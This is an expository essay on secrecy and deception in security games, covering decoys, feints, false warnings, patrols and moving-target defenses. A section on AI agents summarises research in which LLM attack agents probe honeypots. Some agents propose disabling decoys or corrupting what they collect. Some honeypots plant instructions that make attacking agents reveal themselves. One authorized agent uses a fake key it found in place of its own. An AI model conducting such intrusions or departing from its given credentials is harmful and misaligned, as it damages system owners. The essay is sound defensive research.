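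Suppose that an attacker has 100 troops and a defender has 50 or 150 with equal probability. If the attacker learns which, the formulas give the defender 46% of the total value on average. If he doesn't, she gets 50%, the same as if she always had 100 troops, so secrecy here makes up for the entire loss from an uneven budget. If she instead has 10 or 190 troops, she gets 39% when he knows how many she has and 44% when he doesn't, so secrecy recovers only part of the loss.

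Secrecy can be worth far more when each side has to buy its troops. Paarporn and colleagues consider a commander who supplies forces on two fronts. An opponent on each front knows the probability of each possible supply and decides how many troops to buy. If troops are expensive for the commander, randomizing the supply can give four times the net benefit of a fixed supply. Randomizing gains the commander nothing if both sides have fixed budgets and lose whatever they don't use.

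The fourfold gain also appears in a contest on a single front. Suppose the front is worth 100 to each side, and a soldier costs the defender 2 and the attacker 1. If the defender announces a fixed budget, her best choice is about 3 soldiers. The attacker then buys 12.5, and she wins an eighth of the time, which leaves her 6.25 ahead after costs. Suppose instead that she tosses a coin to decide whether to supply 25 soldiers or none, and hides the result. Each soldier he buys, up to 25, raises his expected winnings by 1 and costs him 1, so he has no reason to buy any. She wins the front half of the time and spends 25 on average, which leaves her 25 ahead. This works only if he knows her odds. If he expected the fixed force of about 3, he would buy 12.5 soldiers, and she would win three eighths of the time instead of half.

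### Announcing a move in advance

A defender can also announce where some of her troops will go. In *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games*, one player publicly and irrevocably places troops on a field before the contest. The opponent either matches those troops and takes the field, or gives it up. The two sides then play an ordinary Lotto game on the other fields with their remaining troops.

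If both sides agree on what each field is worth, the weaker side never gains from such an announcement. Suppose the defender has 50 troops, the attacker has 100, and there are two equal fields. Without an announcement, the defender gets 25% of the value. If she announces 25 troops on one field, the attacker matches them and takes it, then fights for the other field with 75 troops against 25, and her share falls to about 8%.

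A stronger side can gain by announcing that it has committed more troops to a valuable field than its opponent has in total. Suppose the defender has 150 troops and the attacker has 100. Without an announcement, she wins two thirds of the value. If one field holds 70% of the value and she announces slightly more than 100 troops there, he has to give it up. She then has about 50 troops against his 100 on the remaining fields and wins a quarter of their value, so she gets about 78% in total. At these strengths, the announcement helps her only if the field holds more than five ninths of the value. With 300 troops against 100, the threshold falls to one third.

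If the two sides care about different fields, the weaker side may gain by announcing troops on the field it values most, because the opponent may then prefer to save its own troops for the other. Announcements are mainly useful for ruling out bad equilibria, since these games can have several, some much worse for the weaker side than others. The gain is usually at most 1% over the best equilibrium without an announcement, but it can be up to 20% over the second-best.

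### Protecting a weak point without revealing it

Announcements and visible guards can also reveal information that the defender would rather hide. An attacker who doesn't know which sites are weak may look for those that have just received extra protection. Powell (2007) analyzes this dilemma in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*. More protection at a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also tell the attacker that the site is weak and so make an attack more likely.

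Suppose a defender has two equally valuable sites. An attack on the first succeeds 40% of the time, or 80% if the site has a hidden flaw, which it does in one case out of four. An attack on the second succeeds 60% of the time. Only the defender knows whether the flaw exists, so the attacker expects to succeed 50% of the time at the first site and attacks the second.

If the flaw exists, a spare guard at the first site would reduce the attacker's chance of success there from 80% to 65%. But if the defender sends the guard only when there is a flaw, the attacker can infer the flaw from the guard's presence. He then attacks the first site, where his chance is 65%, rather than the second, where it is 60%. The defender would do better to keep the guard at home or to send it whether or not the site is flawed, because the attacker learns nothing about the flaw from either policy.

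Powell finds that this pattern generally holds if weaker sites are at least as hard to improve as stronger ones. The defender then allocates her resources in the same way whatever the vulnerability, and the need for secrecy generally outweighs the need to fix the weak site. The result may reverse if weaker sites are easier to improve. If the spare guard in the example reduced the attacker's chance of success at the flawed site to 50%, he would still prefer the second site after learning about the flaw, so she could send the guard even if doing so revealed it.

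### Truth, silence and lies

In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) model a defender who can tell the truth about her defenses, lie about them or say nothing. If the attacker already knows her costs, her values and how well her defenses work, she should tell the truth, as long as it costs no more than lying or silence. Silence or a lie can be better if she knows something about herself that he doesn't. Their review, *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland-Security Resource Allocation* (2010), collects other reasons for silence and lying from earlier work.

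In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (2010), Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz extend the model to repeated encounters and solve numerical examples with two periods. In each period the defender chooses between police patrols, which work at once, and a permanent structure such as a barrier, which is weaker at first but keeps half its strength in the next period. An attack succeeds one third of the time against patrols and half the time against a new barrier. Success is worth 20 to the attacker.

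In one example, patrols have a low cost for nine defenders out of ten and a high cost for the tenth, perhaps because her voters dislike them. An attack costs 8, and the attacker expects to gain 20/3 (about 6.7) against patrols and 10 against a barrier, so he would be deterred if he knew a defender had patrols but not if he knew she had a barrier. For the tenth defender, patrols cost 4, while building a barrier and claiming to have patrols costs 2, so she lies. The attacker knows that some defenders do this, but his expected gain from attacking someone who claims to have patrols is 0.9 · 20/3 + 0.1 · 10 = 7, which is still below 8. With these numbers, the lie would work as long as no more than four defenders in ten told it.

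The cost of attacking determines whether lying is worthwhile for the defender. At a cost of 4 the attacker attacks whatever the defender says, and at 10 he never attacks, so she tells the truth in both cases. In most of the examples where the attacker later sees what she built, lying or staying silent can work only once. If he never finds out, a lie can work in both periods.

Zhuang and colleagues also find cases in which secrecy signals strength. In these cases, one defender in ten has unusually good patrols, and an attack against them succeeds only one fifth of the time. When the attack cost is 4, this strong defender pays 1 to keep her defenses secret. The attacker infers that she is the strong type and does not attack her in the second period.

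This result looks fragile because a weak defender could also pay 1 to stay silent. If the attacker mistook her for a strong defender and left her alone, she would save about 6 in the second period. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge this temptation at an attack cost of 6. In that case, weak defenders always want to imitate strong ones, strong defenders want to distinguish themselves, and an equilibrium exists only if the players randomize.

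### A test with stolen cars

Car theft provides some evidence on how real attackers respond to hidden and visible protection. Lojack is a radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Owners in the United States hid it in their cars with no outward sign, so thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studies Lojack's effects and contrasts it with visible precautions, such as deadbolt locks and barbed wire, which may just send criminals to someone else's property.

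Lojack reached different places at different times, which let Ayres and Levitt compare theft rates as it spread. It began in Massachusetts in 1986, came to South Florida in 1988, and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, theft rates after its introduction fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. The declines were smaller outside the central cities.

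Only a small share of car owners had bought the hidden transmitter, but thieves had to assume that any car might have one. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas, one more transmitter brought society fifteen times as much benefit as it cost. The buyer received less than 10% of that benefit, which suggests that owners left to themselves would buy far too few.

The city figures alone can't show that Lojack caused the declines, since car theft might have fallen anyway. But other crime rates did not change appreciably, so a general fall in crime is a less likely explanation.

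Thieves in Mexico could tell from a car's model and state whether it was protected, because Ford installed Lojack in certain new models in some states but not in others. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) compared thefts of the protected cars with thefts of other models and thefts in other states, and found that the protected cars' theft risk fell by 48%. Thieves made up for about 18% of the prevented thefts by stealing cars without the device in neighboring states.

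Gonzalez-Navarro argues that the benefit to other owners depends on whether thieves can tell which cars are protected. Everyone in the area shared the benefit when thieves couldn't tell, but when they could, it went to the owners of the protected cars and some other owners were worse off. Even so, most of the prevented thefts did not move elsewhere, so visible protection reduced theft overall and was much better than the building with 99 stories would suggest. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies cover different countries and different ways of selling the device.

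For a police force that wants to protect every car, hidden transmitters are clearly better, because a few can deter thieves across a whole city. This resembles the deterrence example, in which the attacker knows the odds but can't see the placement. To be deterred, thieves had to know that some cars carried transmitters. Otherwise, Lojack could still have helped police recover cars, but it wouldn't have deterred anyone until word of the arrests got around.

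## Decoys, feints and selective signals

LoJack protected even cars that didn't have it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. A defender can aim for the same effect with signals about particular targets, such as a warning sign, a parked police car or an announcement. An attacker who knows that some signals are false will give them less weight, but may still have good reason to act on them.

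### Warnings with nothing behind them

*Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) describes airline captains who announce, sometimes falsely, that an air marshal is on board. Suppose the defender randomly assigns 9 marshals among 20 equally valuable flights. The attacker gains 1 if he attacks a flight without a marshal, loses 1 if he attacks a flight with one, and gets 0 if he stays away. The defender loses 2 from a successful attack and gains 1 from catching the attacker.

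Each flight has a marshal 45% of the time, so an attack gives the attacker 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 on average. He attacks, and the defender gets 0.55·(−2) + 0.45·1 = −0.65 on average. A tenth marshal would be just enough to deter him.

Now suppose captains announce a marshal on all 9 protected flights and on 9 of the 11 unprotected ones. The attacker has already boarded when he hears the captain. After an announcement, he has an even chance of meeting a marshal, so his expected payoff from attacking is zero. He gives up, assuming he settles ties in the defender's favor. On the other two flights he hears nothing, knows there is no marshal, and attacks. The defender's expected result rises to 0.1·(−2) = −0.2. The attacker still averages 0.1, and Xu and colleagues prove that the best signals always leave him with the same expected payoff as no signals.

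The limit on empty warnings depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. If success gives him G and capture costs him L, a warning deters him as long as

empty warnings ≤ (L/G) × warnings with a defense behind them.

If the attacker loses as much from capture as he gains from success, each real warning can support one empty one. If he loses three times as much, it can support three. In the equal case, if captains announced a marshal on all 20 flights, 11 of the announcements would be empty, and the attacker would ignore them. Captains therefore have to stay silent on two flights for him to believe the warnings on the other 18.

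In the earlier deterrence example, the attacker gained 10 by attacking on an unguarded day and lost 5 on a guarded one, so warning signs can deter him even if one in three is false. If the defender could afford a guard on only 60% of days and gave no warnings, he would attack every day, and she would lose 4.6 a day, including the cost of the guard. If she put up a sign on every guarded day and on a further 30% of days, he would attack only on the 10% of days without a sign, and her loss would fall to 1.6 a day.

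Warnings help the defender only if she would lose, on average, from the attacks they prevent. In a zero-sum game she would not, because a warning deters the attacker only if he expects to gain nothing by attacking, and then she expects to lose nothing. In the marshal example, however, she would lose 0.5 on average from attacks on flights with an announcement, because she loses more from a successful attack than she gains from an arrest.

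A defender who cares more about arrests may want to lure the attacker in instead. Suppose she gains 2 from catching him and loses 1 if he succeeds, while his stakes are still equal. If she guards a target 60% of the time, he stays away and she gets nothing. But she could make the target look open whenever it is open and on two thirds of the days when it is guarded. It then looks open on 80% of days and is guarded on half of those. If he attacks whenever it looks open, she gets 0.4·2 − 0.4·1 = 0.4 on average.

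Such schemes depend on the attacker trusting the defender's rates. Captains would always be tempted to announce a marshal on the last two flights as well. Xu and colleagues assume that the defender resists because attackers would otherwise stop listening. The defender therefore needs a record of honesty that outsiders can check, which is hard to build if nobody learns afterwards which announcements were false.

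The attacker must also be unable to move from one target to another before attacking. If he could leave the plane and try again another day, he would need ten attempts on average to find a silent flight. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens if he can watch several targets before choosing one.

### Telling the truth selectively

Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*, study an attacker who receives a message from the defender before choosing a target. They prove that the defender gains nothing by revealing part of her placement if the placement is her only private information. But she can gain if she also has private information about the targets.

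Their example is a ranger who protects two rhinos from a poacher. The rhinos graze either on two lowland pastures or on two mountain pastures, one rhino to each pasture, and the ranger knows which from tracking data. She guards one of the two occupied pastures at random. The poacher knows only that the rhinos prefer the lowlands, say 55% of the time. He gains 2 from killing a rhino, loses 1 if the ranger catches him at it, and loses 0.5 if he finds no rhino. A trip to the lowlands gives him

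0.55·(0.5·2 − 0.5·1) − 0.45·0.5 = 0.05

on average, so he goes. The ranger loses 10 when a rhino dies, so her expected loss is 0.55·0.5·10 = 2.75 a day.

Now suppose she truthfully announces on 10% of days that the rhinos are in the lowlands, and says nothing on the others. On a silent day the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place, so a trip to either is worth nothing to the poacher, and he stays home. On the days she announces their location, he kills a rhino half of the time. Her expected loss falls to 0.1·5 = 0.5, because helping the poacher on one day in ten deters him on the other nine.

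In simulations of about 2,475 random games, the defender did better with such messages. She gained more when she had more private information, and less when the two sides' interests were more directly opposed. As with the captains, the benefit disappears in a zero-sum game.

The examples leave no margin for error, because they make the attacker exactly indifferent. If the poacher's gain from a rhino were 2.2 instead of 2, he would hunt on silent days too. The ranger could allow for this by announcing the lowlands more often, so that the poacher expects silence to mean the mountains, but he might then hunt in the mountains, and she would also have to spend more on guards.

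### Feints

A feint is a visible move that suggests a placement the defender hasn't made. Attackers use feints too, as the Allies did in 1944 when they used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to suggest a landing near Calais instead of in Normandy. The economists Kenneth Hendricks and Preston McAfee studied feints as a game in 2006.

A small example shows that a defender can use too many feints as well as too few. Suppose she has one guard for two equal targets, and the attacker can see which target her convoy drives to. If the guard always travels with the convoy, the attacker strikes the other target and always succeeds. If half of the convoys are empty, and the guard travels unseen to the other target each time, the attacker learns nothing from watching the convoy and succeeds half of the time. But if three quarters of the convoys are empty, he can attack wherever the convoy goes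 and succeed three quarters of the time.

Feints are more believable when the defender loses something by sending them. Suppose she loses 0.2 by sending an empty convoy and 1 if an attack succeeds. In equilibrium she still feints half the time, but the attacker treats the convoy as genuine 60% of the time. If he believed it less often, feints would no longer be worthwhile and she would stop using them. Her total loss is 0.6, of which 0.1 comes from the feints.

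The feint fails whenever the attacker sees the guard's real journey. If he sees it one time in five, his chance of success rises from 50% to 60%. The defender then has to hide the guard better, because sending more empty convoys wouldn't help.

### How decoys dilute an attack

A false target can protect real ones without moving any guards. If a defender adds f decoys to n real targets and the attacker can't tell them apart, a target he picks at random is real with probability n/(n + f). If she also hides k guards at random among the real targets, he succeeds with probability

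(n − k)/(n + f).

In the ten-target example with three guards, the attacker's chance of success against f decoys is 7/(10 + f). Two decoys reduce it from 70% to 58%, slightly more than a fourth guard would. Ten decoys halve it to 35%, but another ten reduce it only to 23%.

Decoys can also limit the damage when the placement of guards leaks. Without decoys, an attacker who sees all three guards can avoid those targets and always succeeds. With ten decoys that look like unguarded targets, he has to choose among 17, of which seven are real, so he succeeds 41% of the time.

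All of this depends on how well he can recognize a decoy. Suppose he correctly rejects a share r of the decoys and wrongly rejects a share w of the real targets. A target that passes his inspection is then real with probability

n(1 − w)/(n(1 − w) + f(1 − r)).

If the attacker never mistakes a real target for a decoy, recognizing 90% of the decoys has the same effect as removing them, so the defender needs ten times as many for the same protection. The table shows the chance that a target is real after it passes inspection, assuming ten real targets and an attacker who identifies real targets and decoys with equal accuracy.

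| Attacker's accuracy | 10 decoys | 30 decoys | 90 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 57% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 92% |

Cheap decoys can offset moderately accurate reconnaissance, but not near-perfect reconnaissance. In practice, there may not be many decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a census of about 150,000 industrial control systems exposed to the internet. Roughly one in five appeared to be a decoy or otherwise anomalous, so an attacker who picked one at random would still find a real system about 80% of the time.

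Dilution also matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If he loses little from each failed attempt, adding ten decoys to ten real targets only doubles the number of attempts he needs. The decoys then work mainly as alarms, since legitimate users have no reason to touch them. If he attacks five of the 20 targets at random, he has a 98% chance of hitting at least one decoy. If he has a 90% chance of recognizing each decoy and never rejects a real target, the chance of hitting one falls to about 37%.

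### Human attackers on a network of decoys

The largest controlled test of these ideas is the Tularosa study, which Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyze in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. In the study, 139 professional red teamers, who break into networks to test their security, each had a day to attack a copy of the same simulated network. The analysis covers 123 of them.

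The network had 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, it also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but resisted every attempt to break in. Some participants in each group read a warning that "There may be deception on the network." This gave four conditions, including one with the warning but no decoys.

The table gives the average number of successful exploits that participants reported and the average number of detected attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, against real machines.

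| Condition | Participants | Successes reported | EternalBlue attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

On the networks with decoys, 52% of the commands that named a particular machine named a decoy. Dilution predicts 50% for attackers who can't tell decoys from real machines. But reported successes fell by more than half, so the decoys seem to have done more than draw attacks away from real machines. Participants who hadn't been warned often retried attacks that could never work and blamed their tools or themselves.

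The decoys also worked well as alarms. Every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and he also mistook several real machines for fakes. He wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a monitored decoy system).

The decoys were still useful against participants who had been warned. Warned participants first touched a decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants, and they set off more alerts in total. Some seem to have gone looking for the deception. But only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants.

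Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret the difference in logins as a sign that warned attackers made less progress. The warning could also have made them better at avoiding decoys. The low number of EternalBlue attempts in the last row supports the first interpretation, because those attempts were against real machines.

A warning without any decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some participants blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there. One complained of spending most of the day in "rabbit holes." Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect their simulated network was too tidy and that a real network's quirks would give suspicious attackers more to misread.

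The evidence that decoys reduced theft is weaker. Thirteen participants without decoys downloaded valuable files, compared with six with decoys, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The participants had only one day and faced no punishment if detected. Real intruders can take weeks and have more reason to be careful, which might help them recognize simple decoys like these.

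A second experiment, *The Moonraker Study* by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, placed the deception on the computers themselves. The deception kept participants from completing a specific data theft and left them more confused and surprised.

### AI agents that know the signs

An AI agent can inspect many more systems in a day than a red teamer can, but it won't necessarily recognize a decoy. Cordeiro and colleagues gave three open models (DeepSeek-R1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B) the same scanning tools and asked them to classify services on a test network. Without guidance, the models identified 19% of the honeypots. When the prompt explained the known signs of a honeypot, they identified 97%. They mistook a real service for a honeypot in 4.9% of cases without guidance and in 0.7% with it.

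The models received nearly the same evidence in both conditions. They usually failed without guidance because they didn't connect an odd response with deception, and a paragraph of text corrected this. If these rates held for every kind of service, a defender would need about 1.2 decoys per real target to give an unguided agent an even chance of choosing a fake, and about 33 per real target for a guided agent.

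These honeypots were widely used open-source programs, and researchers had already published ways to recognize them. A decoy built for one organization might be much harder to spot. But Cordeiro and colleagues didn't test any commercial models, which might need less help.

When Cordeiro and colleagues told the agents that honeypots were present and asked for the next step, the agents still proposed attacking 21% to 27% of the services they had identified as honeypots. Some of the proposed attacks were meant to disable the decoy or corrupt the information it collected.

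A decoy can also waste the time of an agent that never recognizes it. PentestGPT, an older attack framework that Cordeiro and colleagues ran with the same models, reached a verdict on only 38% of the honeypots. It often got stuck waiting for replies, and in the worst case rounds averaged 149 minutes, compared with about five for the simpler system without guidance.

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of waste by adding false clues to hacking puzzles while leaving the solutions unchanged. Agents that still solved a puzzle typically took 20 more turns. Some models were largely unaffected, while others followed the decoys or submitted false answers, and GPT-OSS 120B was affected most. The agents didn't know there might be traps, and the models included GPT-5, so the results may overstate how easily newer or better-informed agents are misled.

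Even imperfect recognition of decoys can save an attacker a lot of money. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose among 12 real machines and 8 honeypots. A check before entry caught half of the honeypots and rejected no real machines, which left 12 real machines among 16 candidates. The share of real machines rose from 60% to 75%, as the dilution formula predicts.

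A second check after entry caught all the remaining honeypots and cut the average cost of entering one from $0.50 to $0.04. With four honeypots left for 12 real machines, the amount wasted on honeypots per real machine would fall from about 17 cents to just over one cent. The second check was so accurate partly because all the honeypots blocked outgoing connections and the real machines didn't. With a budget of $5, the agent broke into 3.7 real machines on average, compared with 2.3 when it chose targets at random. This overall success rate is dated because the agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025.

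### Traps built for AI agents

According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), researchers introduced the first honeypots aimed at AI agents in late 2024. These honeypots hid instructions in their responses to make an attacking agent reveal or sabotage itself. Developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, so early success rates are a poor guide to how well the method works on current agents. Newer traps rely mostly on false evidence, such as fake files and passwords.

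An agent may have no reason to examine decoys if it has already found a real way in. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave an agent running on a small local model access to a test system with a real leaked key and several decoys nearby. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them, read the key and took the protected records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the system in 60 sessions with an even smaller model. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak in place and in none after Ghifiardi removed it. When he replaced the leak with a fake key, the agent again never stole the records, but it used the key in 19 of 20 sessions, and the system identified the agent and cut it off. Removing the leak therefore prevented the thefts, and the decoy added a way to detect the agent. Models this small can't show how the best agents would behave,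 but the comparison illustrates a common problem. When an experiment adds decoys and removes a weakness at the same time, researchers can easily give the decoys too much credit.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, combine decoys with redirection. Before any attack, an AI model reads a web application's code, predicts where attackers will probe and plants decoys. When a visitor touches a decoy or attacks one of the predicted weak points, the system redirects all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application that contains only fake secrets.

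| Attacker | Tasks | Real system compromised, no defense | Real system compromised, with decoys and copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used to design the defense | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack framework that criminals and spies used in real intrusions in 2026. With the defense in place, two of the 40 tasks in the second row never ran because of setup failures, and seven runs were invalid because ARTEX had used a web tool. None of the 38 recorded runs compromised the real system. The defense usually redirected ARTEX to the copy within half a minute, and attacks on the copy succeeded in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones.

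This defense doesn't depend on the agent preferring a decoy to the real target. Roh and colleagues contrast it with AgentTrap, another 2026 system, which places decoys beside a weakness the agent can still reach. AgentTrap reduced attack success only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

Much of the benefit may come from detection rather than deception. The most common trigger was an attack on a predicted weak point, and a defender could also respond to that by blocking the visitor. Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking, so their results don't show whether the copy works better. The copy may have an advantage because a blocked attacker knows he has been blocked and can start again under another identity, while an attacker inside a convincing copy may carry on. The system would have to detect an attacker again if he changed identity, but in the experiments he always kept the same one.

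The two attackers responded differently to false information. Across every version of the defense that Roh and colleagues tested, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly called some other item a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, but the two attackers differed in too many ways to attribute this result to the model alone. Both had been instructed to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts. None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

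Decoys also become less reliable as alarms when legitimate users employ AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an authorized agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a fake one it found, and lost its access. If one AI visitor in a hundred were hostile, and 95% of hostile visitors but only 5% of legitimate ones used the decoy, only about one alarm in six would come from an attacker. Ghifiardi recommends treating such an alarm as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a reversible measure, such as the 15-minute suspension used in the tests.

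## Moving defenses before an observation can be used

Decoys mislead an attacker as soon as he observes them. A defender who moves her guards can instead let him see their true positions, as long as she moves them before he attacks.

Whether moving defenses works depends on two lengths of time. One is the delay between the attacker's observation and his strike, which nuclear planners called the "intelligence cycle time," according to the *Acronyms and Glossary* of a 1981 study for the US Congress. The other is the time between one random placement of the defenses and the next.

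Suppose the defender in the ten-target example redraws the guards' positions every midnight. An attacker who sees all three guards in the morning and strikes that afternoon always succeeds. If he needs two days to prepare, the guards have moved before he is ready, and his chance of success is back to 70%. He would then gain from preparing faster but not from better cameras.

Redrawing the placement of defenses makes an earlier observation worthless only if the new placement doesn't depend on the old one. The positions of patrolling guards do depend on where they were a few minutes earlier, because guards can reach only nearby places in that time.

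### Waiting for the patroller to leave

In the 1970s, New York assigned a uniformed policeman to every ten-car subway train. Alpern and Katsikas (2019) write in *The Uniformed Patroller Game* that in the first months the policeman walked from one end of the train to the other and back. If he took one minute per car, a mugger in the end car could wait for him to leave and would know there were 17 minutes before he returned.

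A guard who moves constantly has the same problem if she follows a fixed loop. Suppose she visits ten sites in turn, one per period, and an attack takes nine periods. If the attacker can't see her and strikes at a random time, she interrupts him 90% of the time. If he can see her when she is at his site, that one sighting lets him predict when she will return, so he starts as she leaves, finishes just before she is back, and always succeeds.

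In a later version of the paper, Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas work out how a visible patroller should move. She has a base and n sites to protect. In each period that starts with her at the base, she either stays there or goes to one of the sites, and she must pass through the base to get from one site to another. The attacker waits at his chosen site. He sees her only when she is there, and he can count how many periods she has been away.

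Suppose an attack takes two periods, and let p be the probability that she goes from the base to any particular site. She can catch him only if she is at the base in the first period of the attack and comes to his site in the second. In the first period after she leaves him she is certainly at the base, so if he strikes then, she catches him with probability p. If he waits one more period and she hasn't come back, she may be at another site, too far away to reach him in time. The probability that she is still at the base is (1 − np)/(1 − p), so she catches him with probability

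p·(1 − np)/(1 − p).

With ten sites, a patroller who never rests at the base has p = 1/10, and the formula gives zero because the attacker knows she must be at another site in the second period. To be less predictable, she should stay at the base nearly half the time, which makes p about 5.1%. She then catches 2.6% of attacks. She would catch 5.1% if he struck as soon as she left, and 3.9% if he waited a third period, because by then she is more likely to be back at the base.

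A patroller the attacker couldn't see would catch 10% of attacks. With many sites, wearing a uniform cuts the patroller's chance of catching a two-period attack to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Alpern and colleagues prove that for any number of sites and any length of attack, the attacker should begin in the second period after the patroller leaves, and the patroller should never spend two periods in a row at the same site.

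Being visible hurts the patroller less when attacks take longer. With ten sites, wearing a uniform lowers her chance of catching the attacker from 14.5% to 10% if the attack takes three periods, and from about 38% to 34% if it takes nine. A long attack ends well after the attacker has observed her, and by then she could be almost anywhere.

These results depend on the attacker seeing little. If he had a camera at every site, he could start a two-period attack whenever the patroller was at another site, and she would never catch him. The results also assume that she chooses each move without regard to where she has been. Alpern and colleagues contrast their game with a 2019 model by Kyle Lin in which several patrollers follow a fixed route with varying start times. Uniforms do no harm in Lin's model, because a patroller who has just passed won't return, and the attacker can't tell from seeing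 her when the next one will arrive.

The attacker in the uniformed patroller game always attacks, so the game leaves out deterrence. Alpern and colleagues suspect that deterrence is the real reason so many patrols wear uniforms.

### Networks that change their addresses

In a moving-target defense, a network keeps changing some property that an attack depends on, most often the addresses of its machines. To someone scanning the network from outside, a machine with a new address has in effect moved, and it can do this much faster than a guard can. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) compares this defense with radios that hop between channels to avoid jamming, and with operating systems that load programs at random positions in memory.

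How much protection movement gives depends on how soon the attacker uses what he finds. Suppose a valuable server is at one of 1,000 possible addresses. An attacker who tries them in turn needs about 500 attempts on average if the server never moves, and 1,000 if it moves to a random address after every attempt. Even constant movement therefore only doubles the work of an attacker who strikes as soon as he finds the server. But if he records the address and returns a week later, after the server has moved at random, that address has one chance in 1,000 of being right.

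A network that changes its addresses every hour will frustrate an intruder who scans on Monday and attacks on Friday, but it will barely slow a program that scans all 1,000 addresses in a few seconds and attacks immediately.

Changing addresses also has drawbacks. According to *LLM* (2026), whose title refers to a neural-network method rather than a language model, early systems interrupted network services and needed additional devices. More frequent changes protect better but disrupt services more, so a defender has to choose how often to make them.

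The attacker may also predict the next address if the changes follow a pattern. In *LLM*, the defender instead predicts which addresses the attacker will scan next from those he has already scanned. The network can then try to place a decoy at each of them before he scans it. This should work well against scanning programs that follow a regular order, but not against an attacker who chooses addresses at random, because his past scans would not help predict his next one.

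*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) describes two attempts to measure the effect. Lei and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often on a network that kept changing its addresses, though their evaluation method might not scale to large networks. Taylor and colleagues found that attackers worked faster against a static defense than against a moving one, but were equally able to avoid detection in both cases. Moving addresses seem to delay intruders without exposing them, whereas the decoys in the Tularosa study delayed intruders and also exposed them.

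Movement does little against an attacker who is already inside the network. Employees still need to reach the server after every change, usually by looking up its name in a directory that holds the current address. An intruder who controls an employee's computer can look up the address too. If he controls the server itself, he keeps that control when its address changes. A stolen password or a flaw in the server's software is also just as useful at the new address.

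A defender can also make this kind of knowledge out of date by changing passwords or rebuilding machines from clean copies. But she has to change whatever the attacker is relying on, and she may not know what that is.

Random positions in memory have a related weakness. An operating system usually shifts a large block of code as a unit, so an attacker who learns the position of one part can work out the rest of the block. As with the ring of guards in the ten-target example, one leak reveals much of the placement. The leaked information remains useful until the program restarts.

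### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

One of the most ambitious plans to hide weapons by moving them was for the MX, an American nuclear missile with ten warheads. According to Medalia (1981), in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, many in the United States believed by 1981 that the Soviet Union could soon destroy perhaps 90% of American land-based missiles in a first strike. The missiles stood in fixed silos, which Soviet warheads had become accurate enough to hit.

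President Carter proposed building 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah for 200 missiles. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters. According to DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, the shelters would stand about a mile apart so that one warhead couldn't destroy two.

An attacker who knew where the missiles were would need at least 200 warheads to destroy them, or one for each missile. He would then destroy ten American warheads for each one he used. If he didn't know where the missiles were, he would need at least 4,600 warheads, or 23 for each missile, which is more than he would destroy.

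Real warheads sometimes fail. Medalia uses an 85% chance that a warhead destroys the shelter it is aimed at, a figure from the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently and the attacker spreads the warheads as evenly as possible, the average number of surviving missiles is as follows.

| Warheads used | Missiles left if their locations are hidden | Missiles left if their locations are known |
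|---|---|---|
| 200 | 193 | 30 |
| 400 | 185 | 4.5 |
| 2,700 | 100 | almost none |
| 4,600 | 30 | almost none |
| 9,200 | 4.5 | almost none |

The middle row uses an Air Force planning figure for the Soviet warheads available to attack the MX in 1989, if both countries kept to the limits of the SALT II arms treaty. Half of the missiles would survive if the Soviet Union didn't know where they were.

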